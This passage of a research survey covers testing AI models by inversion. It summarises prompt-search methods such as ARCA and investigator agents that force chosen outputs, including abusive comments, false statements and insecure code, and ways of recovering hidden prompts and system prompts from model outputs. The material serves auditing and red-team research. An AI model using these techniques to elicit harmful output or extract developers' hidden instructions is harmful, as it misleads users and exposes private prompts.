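Both targets depend on details of the model's behaviour that people can't predict and that an independent inverse has no access to. A black-box search could try to reach the targets by minimising the distance from the wanted score. But a miss would again be hard to interpret, because the search itself might have failed.

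### A forward and a backward program in a loop

*Retromorphic Testing* (Yu and Guo, 2023) describes a more general method. A forward program converts one kind of data into another, a backward program converts it back, and the tester compares the result with the original. For example, to test a program that calculates sines, the tester can check that arcsin(sin(x)) equals x. This works only for x between −π/2 and π/2, because many angles share the same sine. For x = 3, a correct program gives about 0.1411, and the arcsine of that is about 0.1416, not 3.

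Starting from the output avoids this problem. For any y between −1 and 1, sin(arcsin(y)) should equal y, whichever of the possible angles the arcsine returns. Keeper also starts from the output. For the output "fire", it uses image search to get any picture in the preimage, then checks that the program treats the picture as a fire.

Yu and Guo tested Microsoft's image-captioning service this way. They gave a sentence to the image generator DALL-E 2, reduced the picture's brightness by 20 per cent, raised its contrast by 10 per cent and asked the service for a caption. The caption's similarity to the original sentence was 0.129, below their limit of 0.6, because the service had called an aeroplane a cylinder. They looked at the picture to confirm the error, since the mismatch could also have meant that DALL-E 2 had drawn the wrong thing. They illustrate the method with six examples and don't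 measure how often it finds faults.

The method can also use the program under test in both directions, as when Google Translate translates an English sentence into Chinese and back. The two steps are then no longer independent, so their errors can cancel out. For example, a program that calculates 1/x should return the original number when applied twice, but a faulty program that calculates −1/x would also pass this test.

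*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works backwards in a looser sense, tracing a language model's answer back to the retrieved documents without generating a new test input. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and looks in the documents for sentences that support or contradict them. On a benchmark of 408 answers, 84.5 per cent of the answers the method flagged contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, and it caught 71.8 per cent of all such answers.

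### Image generators in place of image search

Wan and colleagues decided against image generators, arguing that they need a lot of training data and produce pictures similar to that data. Several tools published in 2025 do use them, because a generator can draw a specific scene that image search might not find.

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) generate test images from written requirements. One requirement is that a driving network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The condition becomes a prompt for an image generator, and the test fails if the network accelerates. When they prompted the generator Flux directly, its images matched the condition but differed from the real camera images. Some showed cars driving in the wrong direction, and the camera height varied. They therefore trained Flux further on real images that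 met the condition, taken from the driving network's training data. This made the tests more realistic but less independent of that data, so a situation missing from it may now be missing from the tests too.

*DILLEMA* (2025) starts from existing photos. A captioning model describes each photo, a language model changes part of the description, and an image generator draws the new version while keeping the scene's layout. Mechanical Turk workers largely agreed that the pictures were valid and realistic.

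*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives a language model access to an image generator and the classifier's confidence scores. The model can request "a dog standing on the grass" five times to see how much the score varies between pictures. These scores could guide a search for inputs that produce the low-confidence answers Keeper couldn't, though the search would then be less independent of the classifier.

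*ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests programs that AI models write to answer questions about pictures. These programs are closer to those Keeper was built for. The paper reports that 33 per cent of the programs that gave the right answer were nevertheless incorrect. Each test pairs a new image with an expected answer. The tests improved performance by 11.4 per cent and reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40 per cent.

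### Tests from the rules in a prompt

*PALM* (Wu, Zhou and Humayun, 2025) lists the possible paths through an ordinary program and asks a language model for an input that follows each one. Like Keeper, it lists the targets in one step and finds inputs for them in another. Wu, Zhou and Humayun found that the language model missed interesting paths when it was shown the whole program at once.

If a program's logic is written as a prompt for a language model, there may be no branches to list. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) argues that branch coverage has limited validity in such software and suggests measuring the variety of prompts and outputs instead. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) targets the rules that a prompt sets for its output. One of its example prompts gives the model a sentence and a word and tells it to return only the word's part-of-speech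 tag.

PromptPex has GPT-5 extract a description of valid inputs and a list of rules for the output. For each rule, GPT-5 also writes an *inverse rule* that contradicts it, such as returning the tag together with its full name. It then writes test inputs for both kinds of rule. A test based on an inverse rule might use the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, to see whether the model returns more than one tag. Like Keeper, PromptPex generates its tests without feedback from the model under test.

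Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models. As a baseline, they asked GPT-5 to write varied and challenging tests without extracting any rules. On all four models, the PromptPex tests led to rule-breaking outputs more often than the baseline tests did, and the inverse-rule tests did so more often than the original-rule tests. The advantage over the baseline was clearest on gpt-oss, the strongest model. They ran each test only once per model.

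Another language model, o4-mini, checked whether each output followed the prompt. It was given the prompt and the output but not the test input, so it could check an answer's form but not its correctness. If the model under test labels a verb as a noun, the output still passes if it is a single valid tag. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge some risk of bias in the judgements because GPT-5 and o4-mini come from the same developer.

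On average, 89 per cent of the rules that PromptPex extracted were in the prompts. Others filled gaps in the prompts. For example, a prompt for classifying news articles didn't specify whether an article could belong to two categories. One PromptPex test for it was a headline about Google's progress in quantum computing, which fits both technology and business. If a model returns both categories, a tester can't tell from the prompt alone whether that is a fault.

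## Finding any prompt that makes a language model give a chosen output

Unlike test generation in PromptPex, a search for a prompt that makes a language model output one particular sentence usually has to use the model's answers as a guide. Two properties of text make this difficult.

Text is discrete, so a search can't change a token slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, far too many to try. A white-box search can calculate a gradient with respect to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but a small step along that gradient almost never ends at another token's vector.

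The output also varies from run to run, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and chat programs usually draw from these probabilities at random. If each token of a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer appears only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. If each token of the answer has a probability of only 0.3 but every alternative is less likely, greedy decoding still always produces the answer, while random drawing produces it about once in 29 billion attempts.

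A hit rate for text therefore means little without the decoding method and the number of attempts. The prompt that works 12 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of giving the full answer at least once in 25 random draws. If the target is a described behaviour, the hit rate also depends on who or what judges the output.

### Reaching a single next token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed their definition of success from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a wanted state. They divide the input into a fixed text x₀ and a prompt u, which the tester chooses and puts before x₀. An output y is *reachable* from x₀ if some u makes the model continue x₀ with y. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a set of texts and targets if prompts of at most k tokens can reach at least a share 1 − ε of the targets. For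 example, if k is 10 and ε is 0.03, prompts of at most ten tokens can reach at least 97 per cent of the targets.

Their experiments used greedy decoding, one-token targets and fixed texts from Wikipedia. For each target, they tried prompts of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, in that order, and stopped at the first success. They found the prompts of four or more tokens with greedy coordinate gradient, a white-box method that uses gradients to pick promising replacements for single tokens and then tests them on the model.

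| Target token | Models | Reached with at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The word that really came next in the article | Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b, Llama-7b | at least 97% |
| One of the model's own 75 most likely next tokens | the same three | at least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | Falcon-7b | 46% |

The first target is easy because language models are trained to predict exactly that word. The third is much harder because nearly all of Falcon's 65,536 tokens are unlikely at any given point in a text. Yet some of the least likely tokens became the most likely one after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens for which the search found a prompt, a token's original rank had little relation to the length of prompt it needed. A short prompt may therefore be able to produce an output that is unlikely after ordinary text.

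The 46 per cent is a lower bound. The only models in which Grivas and colleagues found words that can never rank first were translation models, so the last layer is unlikely to explain the other 54 per cent. The ten-token limit, the influence of the fixed text and the weakness of the search could all contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate them or include a random baseline.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Part of the fixed text's contribution to the layer's output points away from the target. No prompt of k tokens can cancel that part if its size exceeds k times a constant that depends on the layer's weights and the fixed text. A real model has many such layers with other components between them, so the theorem doesn't determine which words a prompt can make the whole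 model produce.

### Changing one token at a time

Longer targets are harder. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, built a white-box search called ARCA, which maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where x is the prompt, o is the output and λ is a weight. The first term scores the properties that the tester wants, for example that x is French and o is English. The second is the logarithm of the probability that the model continues x with o, and it supplies the graded signal that a check for an exact match would lack. If p(o | x) is at least 0.5, greedy decoding is certain to produce o, and it often does so at much lower probabilities. The search goes as follows:

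1. Fill the prompt with random tokens.
2. Choose one position and hold all the others fixed.
3. Estimate how the objective would change for every token that could go there.
4. Calculate the objective exactly for the most promising tokens, and keep the best.
5. Move to the next position, and continue until the model gives the output or the search reaches its limit.

Step 3 would take about 50,000 queries if the search tried each token in turn. ARCA instead calculates gradients at several random tokens and averages them, which gives a rough score for every token in the vocabulary at once. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, uses a single gradient at the current token, so its estimates are less accurate for tokens farther from that one.

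Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2 and GPT-J. The targets were short abusive comments from news websites, 68 of them one token long, 332 two tokens and 592 three. Prompts had two to eight tokens and could not share any token with the target, which ruled out copying. Over all three-token targets, every method failed more often than it succeeded. When the researchers left out targets that no run of any method had reached, ARCA's success rate for three tokens on GPT-2 was 58 per cent, against 29 for AutoPrompt and 4 for GBDA, a method that adjusts probabilities over tokens instead of the tokens themselves. These adjusted rates are generous, because the adjustment is meant to exclude impossible targets but also excludes possible ones that all three methods were too weak to reach.

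In a second test, the researchers searched for prompts that make the model output the names of the 100 US senators. Many of the successful prompts were meaningless lists of capitalised words, so they repeated the search with lower-case tokens only. The table gives the average hit rates.

| Model | Search | Any tokens | Lower case only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ARCA | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | AutoPrompt | 58% | 30% |
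| GPT-J | ARCA | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-J | AutoPrompt | 50% | 26% |

Even this mild restriction lowered ARCA's hit rate by 17 percentage points on both models, and it hardly makes a prompt natural. One lower-case prompt, "runoff embattled elector", produced Jon Ossoff's name. A stricter version of the objective adds the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens, so that the search favours text to which the model assigns high probability, and fixes the opening words, such as "She said". Jones and colleagues give examples from that version but no hit rates, so it is unclear how much requiring natural prompts reduces success. Even without the log-probability term, prompts for GPT-J, the larger model, were more natural than those for GPT-2.

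Some of the results look like factual errors. For example, "Kansas Treasurer" led GPT-2 to output "John Kennedy", a senator from Louisiana. This pair is better evidence of an association between the words than of a false belief about Kansas, because the prompt isn't a question and the model may be continuing a list of officials.

ARCA can also change the output during the search, which helps when the tester wants a kind of output rather than an exact text. It found French prompts with English continuations this way, while AutoPrompt found none. When Jones and colleagues scored toxicity with a neural classifier, the search returned text that fooled the classifier, so they switched to a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of single tokens.

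### Training a model to propose prompts

ARCA starts its search from scratch for each new target output. A *learned inverse* is a second model, trained in advance to take a wanted output and write prompts for it. Its training data are easy to collect, because anyone can run the target model on a million texts and record its outputs.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained such models, which they call investigators, in work led from Stanford and the non-profit laboratory Transluce. Both the investigator and the target were versions of Llama-3.1 8B. For exact texts, the training has three stages:

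1. Let the target model continue a million 64-token passages from web pages, and train the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation.
2. Take 25,000 further continuations as targets and have the investigator write several prompts for each. Compare the prompts in pairs by the probability that the target model gives to the wanted text, and train the investigator to prefer the better one. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
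3. Repeat the second stage from the first-stage investigator, but subtract from the reward when earlier investigators would have been likely to write the same prompt. Combine the investigators from all rounds.

The third stage uses a form of Frank-Wolfe optimisation to find more varied prompts, because the second tends to settle on one strategy. Some investigators learned to write little except "repeat after me" followed by the target. After that prompt was penalised, later rounds produced others, such as opening with a table of facts or writing a passage that leads naturally into the target.

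The table shows the log-probability that the target model assigns to the wanted text (0 means certainty) and the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which measures how varied they are.

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of 25 prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After stage 2 | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

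Combining the rounds lowers the average but gives the best single prompt, since 25 varied attempts are more likely to include a good one than 25 similar attempts. The scores are log-probabilities, not hit rates, and they appear to be averages per token. If −1.23 were the score for a whole passage, the first-stage prompts would give that passage a probability of 29 per cent, which is very unlikely because they mostly match only the target's topic. If the scores are per token, the best prompts give each token a probability of about 0.59. A 20-token target would then appear in full about once in 39,000 random draws, although greedy decoding might still produce it.

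The training objective also rewards natural prompts. With equal weights on success, variety and naturalness, the ideal investigator would write each prompt in proportion to p(x) p(y | x), the probability of the prompt in ordinary text times the probability that it leads to the target y. Suppose prompt A has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in ordinary text and works 10 per cent of the time, while prompt B is a thousand times rarer and works 99 per cent of the time. The ideal investigator would write A about 100 times as often as B. But for the exact-text experiment, Li and colleagues gave variety a weight of 0.6 and naturalness a weight of 0.1. With those weights, the ideal investigator would write B about 14 times as often as A. The investigator's prompts are more fluent than ARCA's, but it doesn't propose them in proportion to how often people would write them.

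The method finds prompts for a described behaviour in two steps. One model writes a response that fits the description, and an investigator then looks for a prompt that leads to that response. Going straight from description to prompt worked much worse. Li and colleagues tested the method on false statements, using 3,600 wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions. For 85.2 per cent of them, at least one of 25 prompts led Llama to a response that supported the wrong answer. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised this to 93 per cent.

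Most of the success came from the first stage, which alone reached 81.7 per cent. Allowing 25 prompts also helps a good deal. If each prompt had an independent 7.4 per cent chance of working, the hit rate over 25 prompts would be about 85 per cent. The study compares its stages with each other but not with the simplest alternative, asking the original question 25 times.

The judge was another copy of the same 8B model, and two published examples suggest that it counted quite different things. In one, the investigator asked a plausible question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama answered, falsely, that the colour of the cape stimulates the bull to charge. In the other, the prompt was a first-person account of turning into a vampire after a bite, and Llama continued the story with an enzyme in the vampire's saliva, which isn't a factual error in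 the same sense because Llama was joining in with fiction.

### Prompts that lead to insecure code

A capable model can roughly invert itself without any training. Hajipour, Hassler and colleagues did this in *CodeLMSec Benchmark* (2023) to find prompts that lead code-writing models to produce security flaws. They gave a model a few examples of flawed code with the prompts that lead to it, and had it write more prompts like them. This *few-shot prompting* works on black-box models. They then used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of flaw, to check the code that models wrote from the new prompts.

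The researchers published a fixed set of these prompts so that others could test other models. Among the five most probable outputs for each prompt, the number of flawed C programs ranged from 203 for CodeGen-6B to 283 for StarCoder-7B, with ChatGPT at 256. For all five models tested, the most common flaw was writing data outside the memory reserved for it. CodeQL analyzes the code without running it, so some of these flaws may be harmless in practice.

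The prompts still worked on models that appeared two years later. In *PurpCode* (2025), the share of secure code that five general models wrote in response ranged from 57.8 per cent for DeepSeek's R1 to 78.1 per cent for Qwen3-32B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.1 per cent. PurpCode-32B, which was trained to write secure code, reached 94.8 per cent. The researchers collected the prompts before the 2025 models existed, so the prompts can't have been fitted to those models' quirks. The flaws more likely come from patterns that many code models share.

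*SecureForge* (2026) looks for harmless requests that lead to flawed code. One example is a request for a "secure" web application that looks up users and their password hashes. It then expands the successful requests into a large, varied set, which it uses to write standing instructions that make flaws less frequent. It measures the vulnerability rate, which is the probability that a request of the relevant kind results in a flaw that a scanner can verify, so a single successful prompt would count for very little.

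### What ordinary requests can reach

Reachability also looks different when the tester samples ordinary requests instead of optimising strings. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, divide the possible outputs into N bands, draw random prompts from a chosen distribution and record which bands appear. The number of prompts they need is the larger of N and

log(δ / N) / log(1 − p),

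where δ is the accepted risk of error and p is the smallest probability that matters. With ten bands and both δ and p at 0.05, this gives 104 prompts. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident of having seen every band that at least 5 per cent of prompts produce. A band that never appears counts as unreachable, but this means only that it is rare among such prompts. Bhargava and colleagues, by contrast, count a target as reachable if a single string out of 10⁴⁷ produces it.

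An output is *controllable* in this framework if the user can reach it from nearly every starting point, which here means at least 90 per cent of a set of opening lines for a conversation. In the main experiment, the user asked for a story with a chosen formality between 0 and 1, and a separate model scored the result. After a miss, the user replied with the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the request, none of three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) could reach the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma could, but SmolLM could not. The models often overshot the requested value after feedback.

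Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that at least one prompt produces a formality of 0 and at least one produces a formality of 1. Those outputs were therefore possible, but ordinary requests for them failed. Larger models did better, though even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, given one turn and no examples, missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

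Results depended strongly on the task. Gemma was almost perfect at producing text of a requested length, from 1 to 10, but poor at matching a requested formality. The best image generator at drawing a requested number of objects, between 0 and 20, was typically off by 3.5. These figures come from small models, and the guarantees hold only for the chosen prompts and scoring method, so the results don't establish limits on the largest current models.

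### Possible outputs and probable ones

A critic can object that a contrived prompt proves very little, because "Repeat after me" will make a language model print almost any short sentence, just as a word processor displays whatever is typed into it. ARCA's ban on shared tokens blocks plain copying, but a voter still wouldn't type "runoff embattled elector". One strange prompt is enough to refute a developer's claim that a model cannot produce some output, but it does not show whether any user will ever see that output.

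One response is to search only for prompts that people might plausibly write. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. The method starts from an ordinary task, has a language model propose an unintended action that could plausibly occur, and makes small changes to the instructions. It then runs the agent and revises the wording based on what happened. Because each run is slow, only the most promising scenarios reach this second step.

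In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of questions instead of single prompts. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model writes categories and another writes realistic questions that fit them. Both are trained on public collections of real user queries. The model under test answers the questions, and a scoring model rates how badly the answers violate a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A filter lowers the score of questions that explicitly ask for bad behaviour. The category's score is the average over its questions, so one extreme result isn't enough to make it high.

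One search method uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes categories of questions. Another repeatedly asks a strong language model what the worst questions so far have in common, then tries variations on the answer. With the same number of queries, both found categories that led to worse responses than categories drawn at random from the natural distribution. This held across 12 principles and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini. The second method was usually faster on a small budget. In one category, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list.

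This largely answers the complaint about contrived prompts, since new questions in the same category tend to produce the same fault. It doesn't show how often the fault occurs, which also depends on how common the category is. If one query in 100,000 belonged to the category and 30 per cent of the answers were bad, a service with a billion queries a day would give 3,000 bad answers daily, but only three if the category were a thousand times rarer.

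The other reply is to measure how often the output occurs. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, writes many scenarios for a described behaviour, runs the model through them and reports the *elicitation rate*, the share of runs in which a judge's score passes a threshold. This rate is more informative than one example, but it covers only the scenarios Bloom wrote.

When the behaviour is very rare, nearly every run scores zero, so the scores can't guide a search. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound, which uses samples from a separate proposal model to give the search a smoother reward, according to the laboratory's talk in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. The resulting number is also a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target model's responses show the behaviour. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce used it to train agents that write realistic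 prompts for open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek. The bound concerns only the responses to a prompt, so a tester still has to consider how many users would write something like it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of an unwanted behaviour across many queries. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the share of its sampled outputs that show the behaviour. If 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one bad output is 63 per cent.

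Their forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probability p among n queries changes as n grows. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p tends to shrink by about the same factor. Suppose the highest p is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 4.1 for 100,000 queries, or a p of about 1.7 per cent. In practice they fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

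They tested this on Claude models with questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

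*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes another approach, which splits a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. If a tenth of all inputs pass a first score threshold, a tenth of those pass a higher one, and so on for six levels, the final probability is one in a million. The method moves towards the target much as a guided search does, but it also records the share of inputs that pass each threshold.

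Both kinds of estimate need a starting distribution that resembles real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source. In their experiment, that source was a language model instructed to write such questions. Prompts from ARCA or an investigator can't replace a random sample in these calculations, because the search picked them for their high elicitation probabilities.

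## Recovering the original input from an output

A search like ARCA succeeds if it finds any prompt that produces the target output, but other tasks require finding the input that someone actually used. For example, a developer who reads online that a model insulted a customer wants to know what the customer typed. A privacy researcher wants to know whether a stranger who sees an answer could work out the question.

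### How much an output can reveal

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a randomly chosen token carries log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits of information, and a random ten-token prompt carries about 156. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit. A recovery method returns one input for each output, so if there are N equally likely inputs and M possible outputs, it can be right for at most M of the N inputs. For yes/no answers to random ten-token prompts, that is at most two of about 10⁴⁷ prompts.

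Real prompts carry less information than random ones, because people write some sentences far more often than others. A method that accounts for what people usually ask can therefore recover common prompts from little evidence.

A class label gives the least information about the original input, and generated text gives more. *Token scores*, the numbers from which a language model calculates the probability of every possible next token, give more still. The model's internal states, the vectors that its layers compute for each position in the text, give the most.

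### Searching for the exact prompt

In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) studied the case where someone publishes an offensive text and claims that a model wrote it, and the model's developer wants to find the prompt or prove that none exists. They tried a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation on 30 real conversations with prompts of under 15 tokens. Both algorithms searched for a prompt that maximised the probability the model gives to the published text.

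In the best case, for 99 per cent of the texts, the search found a prompt that made the text at least as likely as the original prompt did. This figure overstates what the search achieved, because that search started from copies of the target text, which already met the criterion 86 per cent of the time. The search never found an original prompt, even when it ran for 40 hours. With only 30 prompts, though, a true recovery rate of up to about 10 per cent could still produce no successes.

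The output's probability was a poor guide to the original input. GPT-2 gives "Your face is ugly" a probability of 0.39 after a jumble of unrelated words and symbols, but only about 0.000006 after "Your face is pretty." When the researchers started the genetic algorithm from a trained inverse model's guesses, the search made the prompts less similar to the originals.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, had much more success with token scores and a white-box algorithm called SODA, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. SODA avoids choosing between tokens until late in the search:

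1. Give each position in the prompt a list of 50,257 numbers, one per token, all starting at zero. Turn each list into weights that add up to one.
2. Feed the model a weighted average of all the token vectors at each position, in place of a single token's vector.
3. Measure how far the resulting scores are from the observed ones, and use the gradient to change the numbers.
4. Shrink all the numbers slightly towards zero.
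5. Take the token with the highest weight at each position and run that ordinary prompt. Stop if its output matches.
6. Otherwise return to step 2, for up to 100,000 rounds. Clear the optimiser's memory of past gradients every 50 rounds, and restart from random numbers every 1,500.

Small differences between the tokens' numbers have a large effect on their weights. At the setting used for the main tests, a token whose number is 0.1 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight of the other, so the mixture can quickly settle on one token. Removing the shrinking in step 4 cut the recovery rate from 79.5 to 20.0 per cent.

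SODA recovered 79.5 per cent of the prompts given to TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The next-best method recovered 19.7 per cent and ARCA 10.1 per cent. Skapars and colleagues used 10,000 random prompts, 1,000 for each length from one to ten tokens, and gave SODA the full scores for one output token. SODA's figure is an average over all ten lengths, and the rate falls steeply for longer prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered exactly.

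| Model | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens | Average, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2, 85M | 99.3 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 100 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 96.2 | 87.2 | 35.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 99.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 42.7 |

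Recovering the input is about equally hard for the two versions of GPT-2, despite their difference in size. It is harder for both Qwen models, possibly because their vocabulary is three times as large.

Natural text is easier to recover than random tokens. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 95.7 per cent of passages of up to ten tokens from children's stories and 87.6 per cent of those from Reddit comments. With 100 restarts, it recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens. It recovered none of 5,000 longer texts (15 to 24 tokens) containing invented personal data, though it placed 139 of about 20,300 private tokens correctly.

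A separate test varied how much of the output SODA could use. The prompts had at most three tokens, and each search had 1,000 rounds. The table gives the percentage recovered.

| Known for each output token | 1 output token | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token only | 0.7 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| The highest score | 1.6 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| The 5 highest scores | 19.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
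| The 100 highest scores | 91.8 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 scores | 99.9 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

When SODA had all the scores, every prompt it accepted was the original. It also found no false match when given the wrong prompt length, in tests of up to five tokens. With text alone, 98.2 per cent of the accepted prompts were wrong when SODA had one output token, and 15 per cent when it had 25. With 50 output tokens, none were wrong, but SODA recovered only 16.5 per cent of the prompts. The longer text therefore probably contained enough information to identify many of the others, but the search failed to find them.

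Skapars and colleagues also argue that, because SODA finds 90 per cent of random four-token prompts within 1,000 rounds, a failed search rules out a four-token prompt with 90 per cent confidence. But the right level of confidence also depends on how likely a four-token prompt was before the search. If 95 of 100 disputed outputs really came from four-token prompts, SODA would fail on nine or ten of those and on all five of the others. After a failure, a four-token prompt would still be the more likely explanation.

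### What the injectivity proof covers

A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different results. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a language model's map from a prompt to the internal state at its last token is injective. This state is the vector from which the model calculates its scores for the next token. The theorem applies to standard transformers with smooth activation functions and a limited prompt length. If the starting weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and training takes a finite number of gradient steps, each with a step size below one, then with probability one no two prompts share a final state.

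For any two prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final states when the model's weights are θ. Every part of the network is *real-analytic*, which means a power series describes it near every point, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, (θ − 2)² is zero only at θ = 2, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of landing exactly there.

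Nikolaou and colleagues rule out a function that is zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the bad weights, which give both prompts in a pair the same state, still have zero volume across all pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that gradient steps can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so training almost surely doesn't end at bad weights either.

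The theorem doesn't cover the step from internal state to text. Two prompts can have different final states and both get the answer "Yes", so the theorem doesn't make it possible to recover a prompt from a chatbot's reply. Skapars and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to expect different prompts to have different token scores, but rely on their own tests to confirm this.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. The final state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers. Stored in 16 bits each, these numbers hold 12,288 bits, while a random prompt of 790 tokens carries about 12,340. Some prompts of that length must then share a state, by the same kind of counting that Meyer and colleagues used for output texts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart,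 against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They also found no collisions when they stored the weights of several models at lower precision.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains how this result is consistent with transformer layers discarding information. A transformer is not invertible if its inputs can be arbitrary vectors, and a search may then find an input unlike the original that gives nearly the same output. But language models are invertible on real text, which uses only a finite set of token vectors.

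Nikolaou and colleagues also provide a recovery algorithm, SipIt, but it requires the model's internal states at every position of the prompt, not just the last. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens there until one reproduces the observed state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million, while trying every prompt would take about 10⁹⁴. SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

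SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. A company that stores or transmits hidden states is therefore in effect handling its users' text. A prompt can in principle be recovered from the last token's hidden state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this to future work.

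### Guessing the prompt from the answer

A learned inverse can use knowledge of what people usually ask, so it is better suited to cases where only the text is available. Ye, Hu and colleagues built one called Inv2A in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2026). Its *inverse encoder*, the only part that needs training, turns an answer into a series of vectors. The original language model takes these in place of ordinary token vectors and writes the prompt.

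The encoder trains in two stages. It first learns to give similar vectors to answers to the same prompt and dissimilar vectors to answers to different prompts. It then trains on pairs of answers and prompts, so that the language model writes the right prompt from the encoder's vectors. Ye and colleagues trained Inv2A on 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections of instructions and tested it on 500 others from each.

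With Llama-2-7B-Chat, Inv2A recovered 10.43 per cent of user prompts exactly from a single answer. GPT-4o recovered 4.28 per cent after seeing four examples, and an earlier trained inverse recovered 3.99 per cent. *System prompts*, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, are longer and more complex. Inv2A recovered only 0.40 per cent of them exactly, or two out of 500, even with eight answers for each. But GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the similarity of Inv2A's guesses to the originals at 94.2 per cent. The meaning of the instructions may be enough for an attacker who wants to copy a product, but a developer investigating a complaint may need the exact words.

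Ye and colleagues argue that the method works because the original model's internal space already contains the inverse mapping. Their ablation only weakly supports this, because exact recovery fell only from 6.65 to 6.55 per cent when they replaced the original model with Qwen2 as the part that writes the prompt. Much of the success may come from what any capable language model has learned about likely questions.

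### The vector or prompt behind a picture

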